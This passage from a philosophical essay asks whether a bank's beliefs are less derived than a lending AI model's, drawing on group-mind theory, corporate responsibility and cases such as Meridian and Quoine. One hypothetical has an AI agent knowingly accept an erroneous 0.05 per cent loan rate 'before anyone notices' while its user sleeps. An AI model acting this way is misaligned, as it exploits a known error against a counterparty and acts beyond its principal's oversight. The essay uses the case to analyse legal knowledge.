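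This refutes the idea that "the bank believes the café is a good risk" is shorthand for "most of the committee believes it". It is less clear that it refutes Rupert's view that group patterns need no special treatment when they are straightforward combinations of individual ones. His example is great tits, which visit each feeding site in proportion to the food they have found there. If one site has 80 per cent of the food, about 80 of 100 birds will be at it, and the flock will seem to have solved a problem that each bird solved separately. The committee's decision is a less straightforward combination. But anyone who knows the rule and how the members voted on the two conditions can explain the loan without attributing a belief to the bank. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, challenges List and Pettit's account by asking whether group agency is just a fiction, and the committee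 example alone doesn't rule that out.

This mismatch between the bank's attitude and its members' opinions also doesn't show that the bank's attitudes have original intentionality. Suppose the three members type their answers on the two conditions into a spreadsheet instead of meeting. The spreadsheet finds the majority on each condition and displays "lend" if both majorities are "yes". Its output differs from the members' opinions about lending in the same way the bank's attitude does, but few people would conclude that the word on the screen has a meaning that doesn't come from anyone.

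A better defence of the bank would compare its members to brain cells. A person's belief about the café presumably consists of states of her brain, and we don't say that she borrows it from her neurons. So a belief isn't derived merely because the believer is made of smaller things. But no neuron has an opinion about the café, whereas the members' votes are already about the café before any rule combines them. If the members had raised their hands without knowing the question, it is hard to see what the bank would have judged. In the café case, most of the members disagree with the decision to lend, and in that sense it is the bank's own, but what the decision is about still seems to come from the members.

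### Can a mind contain other minds?

Some theorists would exclude corporations more directly, by denying that one conscious thing can be part of another. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam proposed that no creature that feels pain can be divided into parts that each feel pain too. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts work as a unified whole, similarly implies that when one system contains or overlaps with another, only the more integrated one is conscious. On this theory, a bank is not conscious as long as the people in it are more integrated than the bank is.

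These are called anti-nesting principles, and they don't touch a language model running on chips, which has no conscious parts as far as anyone knows. (Tononi's theory denies consciousness to ordinary digital computers anyway, because of how their hardware is connected.)

The recent debate is about whether a whole country could be conscious. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) addresses materialists, who believe that minds are entirely physical. He argues that they should accept that rabbits are conscious, since rabbits are so like us, and that aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious even if their bodies were very different. Denying that the aliens were conscious would be a prejudice in favour of Earth. The United States, considered as a thing with people among its parts, also monitors itself, processes complex information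 internally and pursues goals in sophisticated ways, so by the standards that materialists normally use, it should be conscious too.

Most people find the idea of a conscious group absurd. Schwitzgebel's *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015) describes two ways a materialist can avoid it. She can find a structural feature that consciousness requires and that people have but groups lack, or she can deny that a conscious thing can have conscious members, even when the group has every other feature consciousness requires. François Kammerer chooses the second option, but his ban is narrower than Putnam's. He denies consciousness to a group only if its conscious members stand in a certain functional relation to the whole group, so some groups could still be conscious.

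Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, raises three worries about Kammerer's principle. The principle was meant to exclude the groups that actually exist, but it isn't clear that it does. It also makes a group's consciousness depend, oddly, on details of its members' internal structure. Finally, it looks ad hoc. I think any such principle will look ad hoc until someone explains why consciousness should be unable to nest.

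A blanket ban like Putnam's also has strange results. If clerks did the model's arithmetic by hand, Putnam's principle would imply that their office could not feel pain, because the clerks are conscious, even if chips running the same computation could. Yet replacing the chips with clerks would not change the content of the model's states.

The example suggests that anti-nesting principles concern only consciousness. Putnam's principle is about pain, and Schwitzgebel and Kammerer argue about felt experience. None of them gives a reason why a belief could not consist partly of other people's beliefs, or why such a belief would have to be derived. Rupert leaves felt experience out of his argument against group minds because he thinks including it would make his case too easy.

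To draw a conclusion about intentionality from these principles, a critic also needs something like Searle's view that a state can be intentional only if it is at least potentially conscious. Someone who accepts both must deny that the bank has any beliefs but can leave open whether the model does. That would be a reason to judge the two cases differently, but both the principles and Searle's view are disputed, and neither is about borrowing attitudes.

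### The authors of the training text

A language model's parameters reflect sentences written by an enormous number of people, some of whom had firm opinions about debt, small businesses and bakeries. A critic might say that these people are the model's members, and that its refusal pools their opinions just as the bank's refusal pools the opinions of its committee.

But a committee member's vote is an opinion about this application, and the bank's rules count it towards the decision. Someone who complained online years ago about a café that went bust expressed no opinion about this bakery, and no rule gives her a say in the loan. A committee member who changes his mind before the vote may also change the decision, whereas the model's parameters stay the same even if the author of the complaint has since changed her mind.

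Committee members' postal votes make up the bank's decision because the members judged the question the bank faced, under a procedure that treats their judgements as components of the bank's own judgement. This is true even if the members are asleep when someone opens the envelopes, so the difference is not simply that the authors did their part earlier. Epstein himself doubts that a group's attitudes depend only on what its members think at that moment.

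Epstein uses Matisse's painting *Le Bonheur de Vivre* as an example of something that depends on a person who is not part of it. The painting consists of paint and canvas, but it would not be that painting if Matisse had not painted it. The people who wrote the model's training text are more like Matisse than like the paint. The bank has sources of this kind too, such as former board members who wrote its credit policy and left long before the bakery applied.

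The people who wrote the training text are sources of the model rather than parts of it, which rules out dependence of constitution but not every kind of dependence. On Epstein's account, Matisse did more than cause the painting to exist, because its having come from him is part of what makes it the painting it is. A critic could similarly say that the people who wrote the training text fix what the model's states are about. That would be dependence of origin, and whether the objection is fair depends on what training does with their words.

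## Can a corporation's members give it something an AI system lacks?

So far, the committee members have been a reason to doubt that the bank's intentionality is its own, because its judgement about the café seems to get its subject matter from their votes. But the members are also conscious and can choose freely, and some philosophers argue that a corporation gains consciousness or freedom through them. A language model running on chips has no members from whom it could gain either. Most of these philosophers' arguments are about blame, so applying them to intentionality requires an extra premise.

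### Remorse on the bank's behalf

Suppose the bank's refusal was careless because an officer put another firm's debts in the bakery's file and the committee voted without a check that the bank's policy requires. List and Pettit hold that we can blame an agent if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge the options and has enough control to choose between them. They think corporations can meet these conditions, so the bakery's owner could blame the bank as well as its staff.

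Collins (2022), in *I, VOLKSWAGEN*, finds it puzzling that defenders of corporate blame usually treat a corporation as something like a complicated robot, since we don't blame robots. Collins adds in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights* that a complex machine can draw on plenty of evidence and form judgements about what someone should do. We may doubt that it understands those judgements, but we can doubt the same of a group.

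She concludes that List and Pettit have left out a condition she calls moral self-awareness, a felt awareness that one has done wrong, is doing wrong or is about to. Her main reason is that blame is supposed to make the wrongdoer feel remorse. She also draws on Robert Sparrow's argument that we cannot really punish a machine that cannot suffer, and on David Shoemaker's argument that we can forgive only those who can feel sincere remorse. Present-day machines feel nothing, so they fail the condition.

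A corporation has no feelings apart from its members' feelings, but Collins argues that a member's feeling can belong to the corporation. Imagine that Costa deals with the owner's complaint and becomes painfully aware of a wrong. This awareness is the bank's if it meets four conditions:

1. It falls within the remit of his role. Here, answering for past decisions is part of a committee member's job.
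2. He has it because of his role.
3. He has it while performing his role, so lying awake at home doesn't count.
4. He has it while adopting the bank's point of view. He judges the refusal by the bank's commitments, whatever he privately thinks of them.

When Costa then thinks "I did wrong", the "I" refers to the bank.

On Collins's account, Costa's remorse is also the bank's, although there is only one felt state and Costa is the only subject of experience. She compares this to a member speaking for a group, where only the member speaks aloud but both the member and the group have said something. Remorse also includes attitudes, such as caring about fair treatment, and in this case those attitudes come from the bank. Her own example is a university that drops in the international rankings. A lecturer who privately doesn't care about rankings may still feel humiliated as a member of staff,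 because the university's culture makes rankings matter. Collins attributes the whole emotion to the university, and says that it can't be reduced to the lecturer's feeling, just as a cake can't be reduced to one ingredient. An employee's hunger, by contrast, is usually only the employee's, since few jobs have anything to do with when people should be hungry.

These conditions narrow Collins's account. The clerks who do the model's arithmetic by hand are conscious, but their role in the office is to multiply and add, so a clerk who somehow learned of the refusal and felt bad about it would be stepping outside her role. Conscious parts are therefore not enough to give a system remorse. The second lender, as a company, could have remorse for relying on the model if someone in its complaints department felt it in the right way, but the model would still have none.

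It is still odd for Costa to feel the bank's remorse if he was the one member who voted to lend. If blame is supposed to make the wrongdoer feel something, the person feeling it here is a man who voted the right way. Collins can answer that he feels it as a part of the bank, but that will satisfy only people who already accept that the attitudes behind the feeling are the bank's own. Her contrast with machines also covers only present-day ones. An AI system that had feelings could meet her condition without any members.

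### Design as manipulation

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also thinks that members make the difference, but he rejects the idea that responsibility requires consciousness. He points out that children and people with dementia are conscious, yet we don't usually hold them responsible. He adds that we blame and boycott companies while knowing that they feel nothing. This second observation is weaker, because it shows only that people blame companies, not that companies deserve it. He grants that machines can have states that represent the world, goals to pursue and a working concept of harm, but he argues that they lack control.

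Courtenage's argument starts from a case of hidden manipulation. X wants Z to suffer and secretly limits Y's options to those that would harm Z. If Y picks one of them because Y really wants to, Y may still be responsible. In a second version, X instead plants beliefs and desires in Y's mind, so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything but harm Z. Y acts on them without knowing where they came from. Courtenage says Y isn't responsible in this case, because X has interfered with Y's ability to choose.

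He thinks that designing something is like planting those beliefs and desires in it. A company's founders give it a purpose and policies for pursuing that purpose, and the developers of a facial recognition program decide what it should look for. Otherwise, the founders and developers could not rely on the company or the program to achieve their goals. It seems to follow that neither companies nor machines are ever responsible for anything.

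Courtenage exempts companies because their members have free will that the company's design did not produce. For example, directors who come to care about the environment can rewrite the company's policies. Since the company's will depends on its members' wills, its design controls it only partly, and he holds that manipulation excuses only when it is total. A machine also has people around it, such as administrators and users, but he describes them as merely associated with it. Its developers can revise it, just as directors can revise a company's policies, but he says a company is free because free people are part of it, not because its policies can be revised.

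Courtenage considers whether randomness or self-modification could let a machine escape its design. Randomness matters for a language model whose software draws its tokens at random. A person who throws dice to decide whether to do something harmful is still responsible, but only because she chose to rely on the dice, whereas a machine's designers made that choice for it. As for self-modification, Courtenage replies that a machine that rewrites its own code still evaluates the changes by standards from its original design.

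Courtenage concedes that a weak design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. He imagines a robot built to make people happy by being happy itself. It has only a general definition of happiness and has to learn the rest from the happy people it meets. Teachers and others also shape people without taking away their freedom, so a designer's influence may excuse a machine only above some threshold. Courtenage doesn't say where this threshold lies, or even how to define it.

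This is a serious gap, because his contrast between companies and machines depends on which side of the threshold a trained system falls on. He assumes that designers bind today's machines tightly to specific goals. That may be true of a program that only sorts faces, but the second lender's model learned to continue text of every kind before the lender told it to assess loans. Without a threshold, we can't tell whether its design controls it totally or only in part.

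### Members as an excuse

Bhargava and Velasquez start from the same difference and draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that a corporation can act only through its members, so if its members are responsible for something bad it does, the corporation had no way to refuse. They compare it to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that she can do only what he wants. Such a person has an excuse, and they think a corporation nearly always does too.

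An AI system doesn't act through anyone, so it lacks the excuse a corporation has in acting through its members. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a racist programmer who writes a program for approving mortgages and later gives up his racist beliefs. The program goes on discriminating, but if all the members of a racist group gave up their racist beliefs, they would begin to remove its racist policies. Bhargava and Velasquez leave open whether AI systems are responsible. They conclude only that someone defending the responsibility of AI systems has one problem fewer than someone defending corporate responsibility, and so has no reason to base the argument on corporations.

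So Courtenage thinks the members make the bank free, while Bhargava and Velasquez think they take its freedom away. They disagree largely about whether the members are part of the bank or act on it from outside. The evil neuroscientist is not part of his victim, who presumably had intentions of her own before he interfered. The committee's vote gave the bank its view about the bakery, so there was no earlier view to override. If the members are parts of the bank in this way, the comparison with the neuroscientist fails.

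That doesn't prove Courtenage right. A group of free people need not be free itself. A queue, for example, makes no free choices. The members' freedom can affect the bank's decisions only through its procedures, and the loan to the café shows how small that effect may be. The members voted freely on the two conditions, but the credit policy turned their votes into a loan that two of the three opposed. In Courtenage's terms, the policy is part of the bank's design. The case is also awkward for Bhargava and Velasquez, because most of the members did not want the bank to lend. They can reply that the decision still came from the members' votes. But cases like this, which are the best evidence that a bank has attitudes of its own, are also the ones in which its decision depends most on its design and least on what its members wanted.

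### Why Baddorf denies that corporations have minds

All of these arguments are about responsibility. Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, begins with minds and gets to responsibility only afterwards:

1. If collectives are not capable of phenomenal consciousness, they do not have minds.
2. If collectives do not have minds, they cannot be accountable in their own right.
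3. Collectives are not capable of phenomenal consciousness.
4. So collectives cannot be accountable in their own right.

His first premise relies on phenomenal intentionality, the theory that original intentionality is found in conscious experience and that everything else gets its intentionality from there. Following Terence Horgan and Uriah Kriegel, he pictures a mind as a core of conscious states surrounded by a layer of unconscious ones. The unconscious states, such as memories, are mental because they are connected to the core in the right way. On this view, a thing with no conscious states can't have unconscious mental states either.

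This resembles Searle's connection principle, but Baddorf objects that Searle's version excludes some states of the visual system that can never become conscious. His own view can include them if they are suitably connected to experience. He also thinks his view correctly implies that viruses have no minds, although some of their states have functions, and that imaginary creatures with experiences but no tendency to behave in any way do have minds. But he acknowledges that he assumes the underlying theory of intentionality without defending it.

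Baddorf accepts that the bank's finding is about the bakery. He thinks it has derived intentionality because an ideal observer would find it useful to treat the bank as having such a state. This dependence on interpretation is unusual because the observer is hypothetical. If staff, customers and courts all stopped reading the bank's records, an ideal observer could still find it useful to interpret them, so the finding need not lose its content. On Baddorf's account, the test for interpretation is therefore less of a problem for the bank than the word "derived" suggests.

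For the second premise, Baddorf uses "accountable" in a narrow sense, to mean being a fit target for the kind of anger in which the victim wants the offender to feel what the victim went through. A company that feels nothing cannot be a fit target for that anger, though we can still disapprove of its decisions and impose sanctions on it. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess have argued that a company can have a functional counterpart of guilt, an internal disorder that makes it notice a wrong and change its behaviour. Baddorf accepts that something could play this role without feeling, but he thinks the victim wants more than a change of behaviour.

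He regards the third premise as the least controversial, and remarks that corporations' lack of consciousness isn't temporary, as a sleeping person's is. But *What it might be like to be a group agent* defends the idea of group consciousness, partly because accountability may require consciousness.

Baddorf writes about collectives, but his first premise also applies to a language model. If the model feels nothing, it has no mind, and any intentionality it has is derived. The same conclusion would apply to the bank for the same reason, unless its members can give it consciousness.

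### Can a bank share a member's thought?

Baddorf thinks they can't. He discusses Andy Clark and David Chalmers's well-known example of Otto, who has a poor memory and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. Some philosophers say the notebook is literally part of Otto's memory. Baddorf replies that even if it is, it extends Otto's mind and doesn't create a second mind belonging to Otto and the notebook together. On this reasoning, if the bakery's file becomes part of any mind when Costa consults it, it becomes part of Costa's. If several people use the file, it may be part of each person's mind without being part of the bank's.

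Overgaard and Salice (2019), in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, make a related objection to the view that groups can have beliefs without any consciousness of their own. They argue that a state is a belief only if its owner is disposed to access it. An officer who looks up the bakery's file has access to the finding, but it isn't obvious that the bank does.

Collins's account is about blame and emotion, but it suggests a reply. If Costa's awareness is also the bank's, the bank has a conscious state and therefore the kind of core that Baddorf requires. A critic may object that whatever a member supplies to the bank is derived by definition, because it comes from someone else.

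Whether a member can give a corporation original intentionality depends on how the member supplies it. Suppose Costa concludes that the bakery can't repay and writes this in the file. The note is separate from his thought and gets its meaning from him and from the language he writes in, so its intentionality is derived, like that of the French sentence. But Collins says that there is only one felt state, which we attribute to both the member and the group. If so, no content passes from one state to another, and the bank's thought about the bakery is Costa's thought, with whatever original intentionality that has. The definition of "derived" doesn't rule this out.

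The difficulty is explaining why the thought is the bank's as well as Costa's. Collins says that Costa has adopted the bank's point of view, which consists of the bank's own beliefs and preferences. But he can't adopt the bank's view of the bakery unless the bank already has one. Collins takes her account of these attitudes from theories on which a group has them because of its internal procedures or because they help observers explain what it does. The critic asked whether such attitudes are about anything except through people. Costa's consciousness may add a feeling to them, but it can't give them their content, because they must already have content before he can adopt them.

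Sharing would also fail to explain most of the bank's supposed beliefs. Nobody at the bank is thinking about the bakery at three in the morning, yet the bank supposedly still believes that the bakery can't repay. The bank's file is a poor counterpart to the sleeping brain in Searle's example, because it can produce a conscious thought in whoever opens it only in the way any library book can.

### Agency without experience

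All of this matters less if agency doesn't require consciousness. Hess (2018) argues in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* that firms can be moral agents in Kant's sense without being conscious. A firm can act on principles that everyone could follow, and it can give itself those principles. If morality also requires insights gained through empathy, a firm can draw on those too. These insights presumably come from people who can feel, such as its staff. But an AI system can draw on what empathetic people have written, so the firm wouldn't obviously have an advantage.

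A corporation is a slightly awkward example of agency without consciousness, because it contains conscious people. A critic could say that their consciousness makes group agency possible, as Semler (2025) notes in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Semler therefore argues that a moral agent could exist that contains no consciousness at all. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport for Zurich because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. They can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any special feeling of wanting. The most popular theories of belief define it by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal role, and none of these seems to require experience.

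Semler then turns to moral understanding, which seems more likely to require feelings. A person who has never been a refugee can still understand why being one matters morally. We also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. An obvious reply is that all of these people have felt something, and that a small amount of experience may be necessary for any moral understanding. Semler admits that nothing that now exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that this is possible is partly speculative, but argues that opponents must explain why that small amount of experience should be necessary.

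The same reply works against the examples of belief. The person who packs a passport is conscious, so on Baddorf's picture the belief about Switzerland belongs to the outer layer of a mind that has a core. The examples show that a belief need not be felt, but Semler has to rely on the theories of belief to show that something could have beliefs without ever feeling anything. A defender of phenomenal intentionality will say that those theories leave out the source of original content.

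### From blame to intentionality

Of all these arguments, only Baddorf's first premise is already about where intentionality comes from. Each of the others needs a further premise.

Courtenage's argument would apply to content only if we added the premise that beliefs and desires chosen by others are about things only because of whoever chose them. This premise is false of people. If a hypnotist makes a loan officer believe that the bakery is insolvent, the officer may not be to blame for refusing the loan, but the belief is still his and still about the bakery. Courtenage himself says that a machine controlled by its design has states that represent the world. His argument therefore gives us no reason to call the model's content derived.

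The excuse that Bhargava and Velasquez give to corporations has the same limitation, because the neuroscientist's victim has a real intention even though the neuroscientist implanted it. To turn the excuse into an objection to the bank's attitudes, they would need to add that those attitudes get their subject matter from the members' attitudes. That repeats the complaint about votes, which the excuse doesn't support any further. Bhargava and Velasquez also never argue that corporations or AI systems have beliefs. They grant beliefs and intentions to corporations for the sake of argument, so that they can discuss responsibility, and that concession isn't evidence about the model.

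Hess and Semler would need the premise that a state has original intentionality if it guides action as a belief does. That premise would apply equally to the bank and the model, provided that both have such states, so the bank's conscious members would give it no advantage.

Collins's claim that a bank can share a member's felt state needs the further premise, which Baddorf assumes, that felt awareness is a source of original intentionality. Together, the two claims make the best available case for favouring the bank over a model that feels nothing. But Baddorf would reject Collins's claim, because he holds that the members' conscious states give rise to no mind except the members' own. Someone who accepted both claims would still have to explain how the bank's point of view came to be about the bakery before any member adopted that point of view.

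## Does creation by law settle what a corporation believes and intends?

If the bank had a point of view before any member adopted it, the law may have supplied that point of view. The bank exists because its founders filed papers with a registry and an official accepted them, whereas engineers built the second lender's model without any such step. A critic could argue that a company's beliefs and aims come from the legal act that created it, and so are as derived as a banknote's value.

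### What a charter does

A company's founding document, here called its charter, has different names in different countries. When the registrar accepts it, a new legal person comes into existence that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The charter sets out the company's purpose, which can be very broad, and any limits on its powers. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, lets founders write that the company may do anything lawful. The charter, company law and the company's internal rules together determine whose acts count as the company's. For example, a bank refuses a loan when the three members of its loan committee vote against it, but not when three customers do.

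Lawyers have long disagreed about what incorporation creates. According to the fiction theory, only human beings are persons, and a company is one only by legal pretence. Pettit traces this idea to Pope Innocent IV, who argued in the 1240s that the Church could not excommunicate a corporate body because it was only a *persona ficta* and had no soul. But the Latin word *ficta* can mean either invented, like a character in a novel, or fashioned, like a pot. Some later medieval lawyers held that corporate persons were artificial but real, and Pettit agrees with them. In his view, a group that keeps its judgements coherent and acts on them is an agent, and it is no less real because people organised it.

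Supporters of the real-entity theory, such as the German jurist Otto von Gierke, say that organised groups exist before any legislator recognises them. On their view, incorporation gives legal standing to a group that already exists.

Neither theory settles what the bank believes about the bakery. The law might make the bank a legal person, count somebody's state (such as Costa's knowledge that a file contains an error) as the bank's, or fix what a state of the bank is about. These are easy to confuse. If the law only counts Costa's knowledge as the bank's, the critic can say that the bank has that knowledge because the law attributes it to the bank, but that the knowledge is about the file because Costa's is.

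Legislators can sometimes fix content too. Suppose a statute deems a company to know the contents of any letter delivered to its registered office. A letter about the bakery's debts arrives at the bank's registered office, and nobody opens it. In law the bank now knows about the debts, but only because of the statute. The committee will decide exactly as it would have without the letter. The deemed knowledge explains what a court may later do to the bank, but it doesn't explain anything the bank does. List's argument for corporate beliefs is based on what we need to explain a company's behaviour. It therefore doesn't support deemed states like this one, and a defender of the bank can admit that they are wholly derived.

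### Policies and procedures

By contrast, the bank's finding that the bakery can't repay does affect what the bank does next. Peter French's *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) explains such findings through what he calls a corporate internal decision structure. This consists of an organisational chart, which shows who reports to whom and who may decide what, and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's. Some rules concern procedure, such as who has to approve a decision, and others require the decision to fit the company's established policy. French argues that when a decision meets these rules, we can truly describe the company as acting for reasons of its own.

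On this account, the bank's reasons can differ from its members' reasons. Suppose Brandt votes against the bakery because he dislikes the owner. The bank may still have refused the loan because the bakery couldn't repay it, since that is the reason for refusal under the bank's policy and its officers will act on it when the bakery next applies.

A bank's charter has little to do with what it concludes about a loan application. A bank with a cautious credit policy might refuse a bakery, while another with an identical charter and a generous policy lends to it. The law has given both banks the same purposes and powers. If they swapped credit policies but kept their charters, we would expect their conclusions to change too.

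Groups without a charter can also reach findings and act on them. Suppose twelve shopkeepers pool their savings, agree on rules for lending to one another and elect three members to apply the rules, but never register the club. The club can find that a member is a bad risk, record the finding and act on it after all three assessors have stepped down. If a court ruled that the club did not legally exist, the club would still refuse the member a loan. A criminal gang can be organised in much the same way, even though the law forbids it.

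A shell company is the reverse case. It has a charter, a registered office and a director who signs one form a year, but no staff. Its charter may give its purpose as trading in timber, but nobody would use this purpose to predict what the company does, because it does no business. So a charter is neither necessary nor sufficient for the states that French describes.

A critic could reply that the bank's policies bind its staff only because company law gives the board authority to make them. This is true, but that authority is general, so a policy of lending to every bakery in the country would have been equally binding.

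This answers the test for conferral, which was whether an authority could change the bank's conclusion just by declaring it changed. Parliament could pass an act declaring that the bank had approved the loan all along. The bank would then owe the bakery money, but the act would not explain why the officers had turned the owner away. A resolution of the bank's own board might change the bank's view, but only if the staff started to act on it, and that looks more like a person changing her mind than an outsider assigning her a belief.

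The bank's judgement still depends on people, because the board wrote the policy and the members' votes were about the bakery before anyone counted them. But the legislators are not among the people who supply its content. The objection to the bank named them alongside the committee and the board, and it would be stronger if it named only the committee and the board.

### How courts decide what a company knew

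Courts often have to say what a company knew or intended, and their method supports this division. For most of the twentieth century, English judges looked for the person who was the company's "directing mind and will". Viscount Haldane had used the phrase in a case about whether a company was itself at fault when its poorly maintained ship ran aground. About eighty years after that case, another judgment ended the phrase's special status, according to a lecture from Lincoln's Inn (2018), a London society of barristers.

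That judgment was the Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). Meridian was an investment company in Hong Kong. Its chief investment officer, Koo, and a senior portfolio manager, Ng, had joined a scheme to take over a cash-rich New Zealand company and use its assets for their own purposes. They used money that Meridian managed to help buy 49 per cent of the target company's shares. New Zealand law required Meridian to give notice of such a holding once it knew about it. Meridian's board and managing director knew nothing, and no one at the company gave notice.

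The New Zealand Court of Appeal held that Meridian knew, because Koo was its directing mind and will. The Privy Council reached the same result without deciding whether he was. Lord Hoffmann explained that a company's rights and duties depend on rules of attribution, which determine whose acts count as the company's. A court looks first to the company's constitution and company law, then to the general rules of agency. If these would defeat a statute's purpose, the court has to work out a special rule for that statute. Here the purpose was prompt disclosure, so the Privy Council attributed to Meridian the knowledge of whoever had bought the shares with its authority.

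Lord Hoffmann also remarked, in the Privy Council's judgment, that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only the applicable rules. He was explaining what it means in law to say that a company can or cannot do something. The remark sounds like the fiction theory, and a critic of corporate minds might quote it, but he did not address French's question of whether a company's policies and procedures give it reasons of its own.

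Under the rules, a company can also know something for one legal purpose and not for another. The UK Supreme Court has since declined to attribute directors' knowledge of a fraud to their company when the company was suing them. One judge thought this was more a part of the general rule than an exception to it. A belief that guided the company's behaviour would not depend on who was suing whom, so legal knowledge must be different from that kind of belief.

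Even so, in *Meridian* Koo knew about the shares because he had bought them. The court chose a rule of attribution that made his knowledge count as Meridian's, but the content of that knowledge came from Koo.

### Whose knowledge counts when software acts

When software makes a deal, there may be no one in Koo's position. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020, concerned 13 trades on a cryptocurrency exchange in April 2017. Quoine, which ran the exchange, had changed some passwords but forgotten to update one of its programs, which stopped placing orders, leaving few orders on the exchange. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, on their behalf at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose software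 had offered ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were not binding because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known or ought to have known of it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. The price came from Maxime Boonen, a director who had written nearly all the software. He had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback so that the program would have a price to use even if there were no other orders on the exchange.

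The majority doubted that there had been a relevant mistake, since the customers were wrong about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of the contracts. Assuming there had been one, the judges asked what Boonen knew between writing the program and the trades. They asked whether he wrote it when he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to profit from that. The trial judge had found that his main aim was to protect the firm if something unexpected happened, so the contracts stood.

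The majority justified looking to the programmer by saying that the software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. They treated this as equivalent to saying that the program did only what its programmer had told it to do and could not develop its own responses. For a trained system these are different properties. If the second lender's software always picks the model's most likely token, the same file should produce the same answer every time. Yet no programmer chose that answer, and nobody can explain it the way Boonen could explain his 10 bitcoin. Boonen's knowledge was relevant because he had picked the number. If he had written a program to choose at random between two prices, it would not have been deterministic, but his reasons for choosing those prices would still have mattered.

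So the reasoning in *Quoine* doesn't carry over well to trained systems. Suppose the bakery's owner asks an AI agent to find her a cheap loan. Because of a fault, a lender's website offers 0.05 per cent interest instead of 5 per cent. The agent writes in its reasoning that the rate is almost certainly an error and that it should accept before anyone notices, and then it accepts. The agent's developers had never thought about this lender, and the owner was asleep. If the court looks only at what these people knew, it will find that nobody on the bakery's side knew of the mistake, even though the agent's records contain a sentence describing it.

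Part of the majority's approach would still apply, because they also counted what the person running a program learns before the contract. An owner who read the agent's reasoning and let it continue could not plead ignorance. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances, a test that works for any kind of system. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". For Mance it was enough that anyone who saw the trades would have recognised a fundamental error. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". Under his test, the lender could escape the 0.05 per cent loan without the court having to decide whether the agent had known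 anything.

That is convenient for courts, but it means neither approach helps much with intentionality. The majority found the relevant state in a man's mind, and Mance would have relied on a hypothetical trader. A court might instead treat the agent's own finding as the bakery's knowledge, as the Privy Council treated Koo's knowledge as Meridian's. Koo undoubtedly had that knowledge, but the court would have to find that the agent had a state that was really about the lender's error, or else deem it to have one.

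### Intent without personhood

Gervais and Nay think that courts can attribute intent and responsibility to an AI system without deciding whether it is a legal person with rights. American statutes already recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without a human reviewing them at the time. As Gervais and Nay read these statutes, the decision to use the system for transactions supplies the intent that contract law requires.

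Gervais and Nay would look for signs of purpose in behaviour, as criminal courts do. They argue that when people adapt to obstacles, courts take it as evidence that they acted on purpose. In the fifty trials of their experiment on persistence, the AI agent usually tried another approach when it met an obstacle. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different objective.

Under this scheme, a court can attribute other people's acts and knowledge to the bank because the bank is a legal person. The model is not one, so a court can only attribute its conduct to somebody else, such as the lender that uses it. But Gervais and Nay also say that the law has never required intent to be "original", and they give corporate intent as an example of openly derivative attribution. If they are right, the bank's legal personhood is no evidence that its intentionality is less derived than the model's.

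Legislators could give AI systems the legal status they lack. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering whether to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, recounts that hundreds of experts signed an open letter opposing the idea and that later EU proposals dropped it. The essay contrasts two arguments for such a status. In 1972 Christopher Stone proposed legal rights for trees and rivers as a way for people to protect what they value. More recent writers argue from how AI systems behave and how people deal with them. Stone's argument doesn't require a river to have beliefs, and a law that let someone sue on a river's behalf would not give it any.

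The same goes for a language model. Suppose one country makes the second lender's model an electronic person and a neighbouring country does not, and the lender runs identical copies in both. The copies would perform the same computation on the bakery's file, so it is hard to see how their internal states could represent different things. A regulator could change what the output means. If a new rule defined "high risk" as owing more than twice one's annual income, a letter containing those words would mean something different once the rule took effect. The model would keep sorting applicants as before until somebody changed its instructions or retrained it. The bank might adapt sooner, but only because its staff had read the rule.

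### A charter and a code of conduct

Some AI developers write documents that look a little like corporate charters. Microsoft has published a draft code of conduct for its own models, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (*THE Journal*, September 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability and finishing a task, and requires models to accept being shut down. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

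Filing a charter is enough to create a company. But publishing the draft did not change the models Microsoft already had, so if one of them accepted shutdown that week, the draft was not the reason. This might suggest that a company can be given goals just by declaring them, whereas a model has to acquire them.

But filing a charter immediately changes only legal facts. The shell company has had the legal purpose of trading in timber since it was registered, yet it has never tried to sell any. That purpose becomes a goal that explains the company's behaviour only if people read or hear about it and organise their work around it. Like a charter, a code of conduct for an AI model doesn't create a working goal merely by existing. It has to affect the model's behaviour, either through training, which raises the separate question of whose goals training produces, or through instructions that the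 model processes each time it runs.

### Recognition by other people

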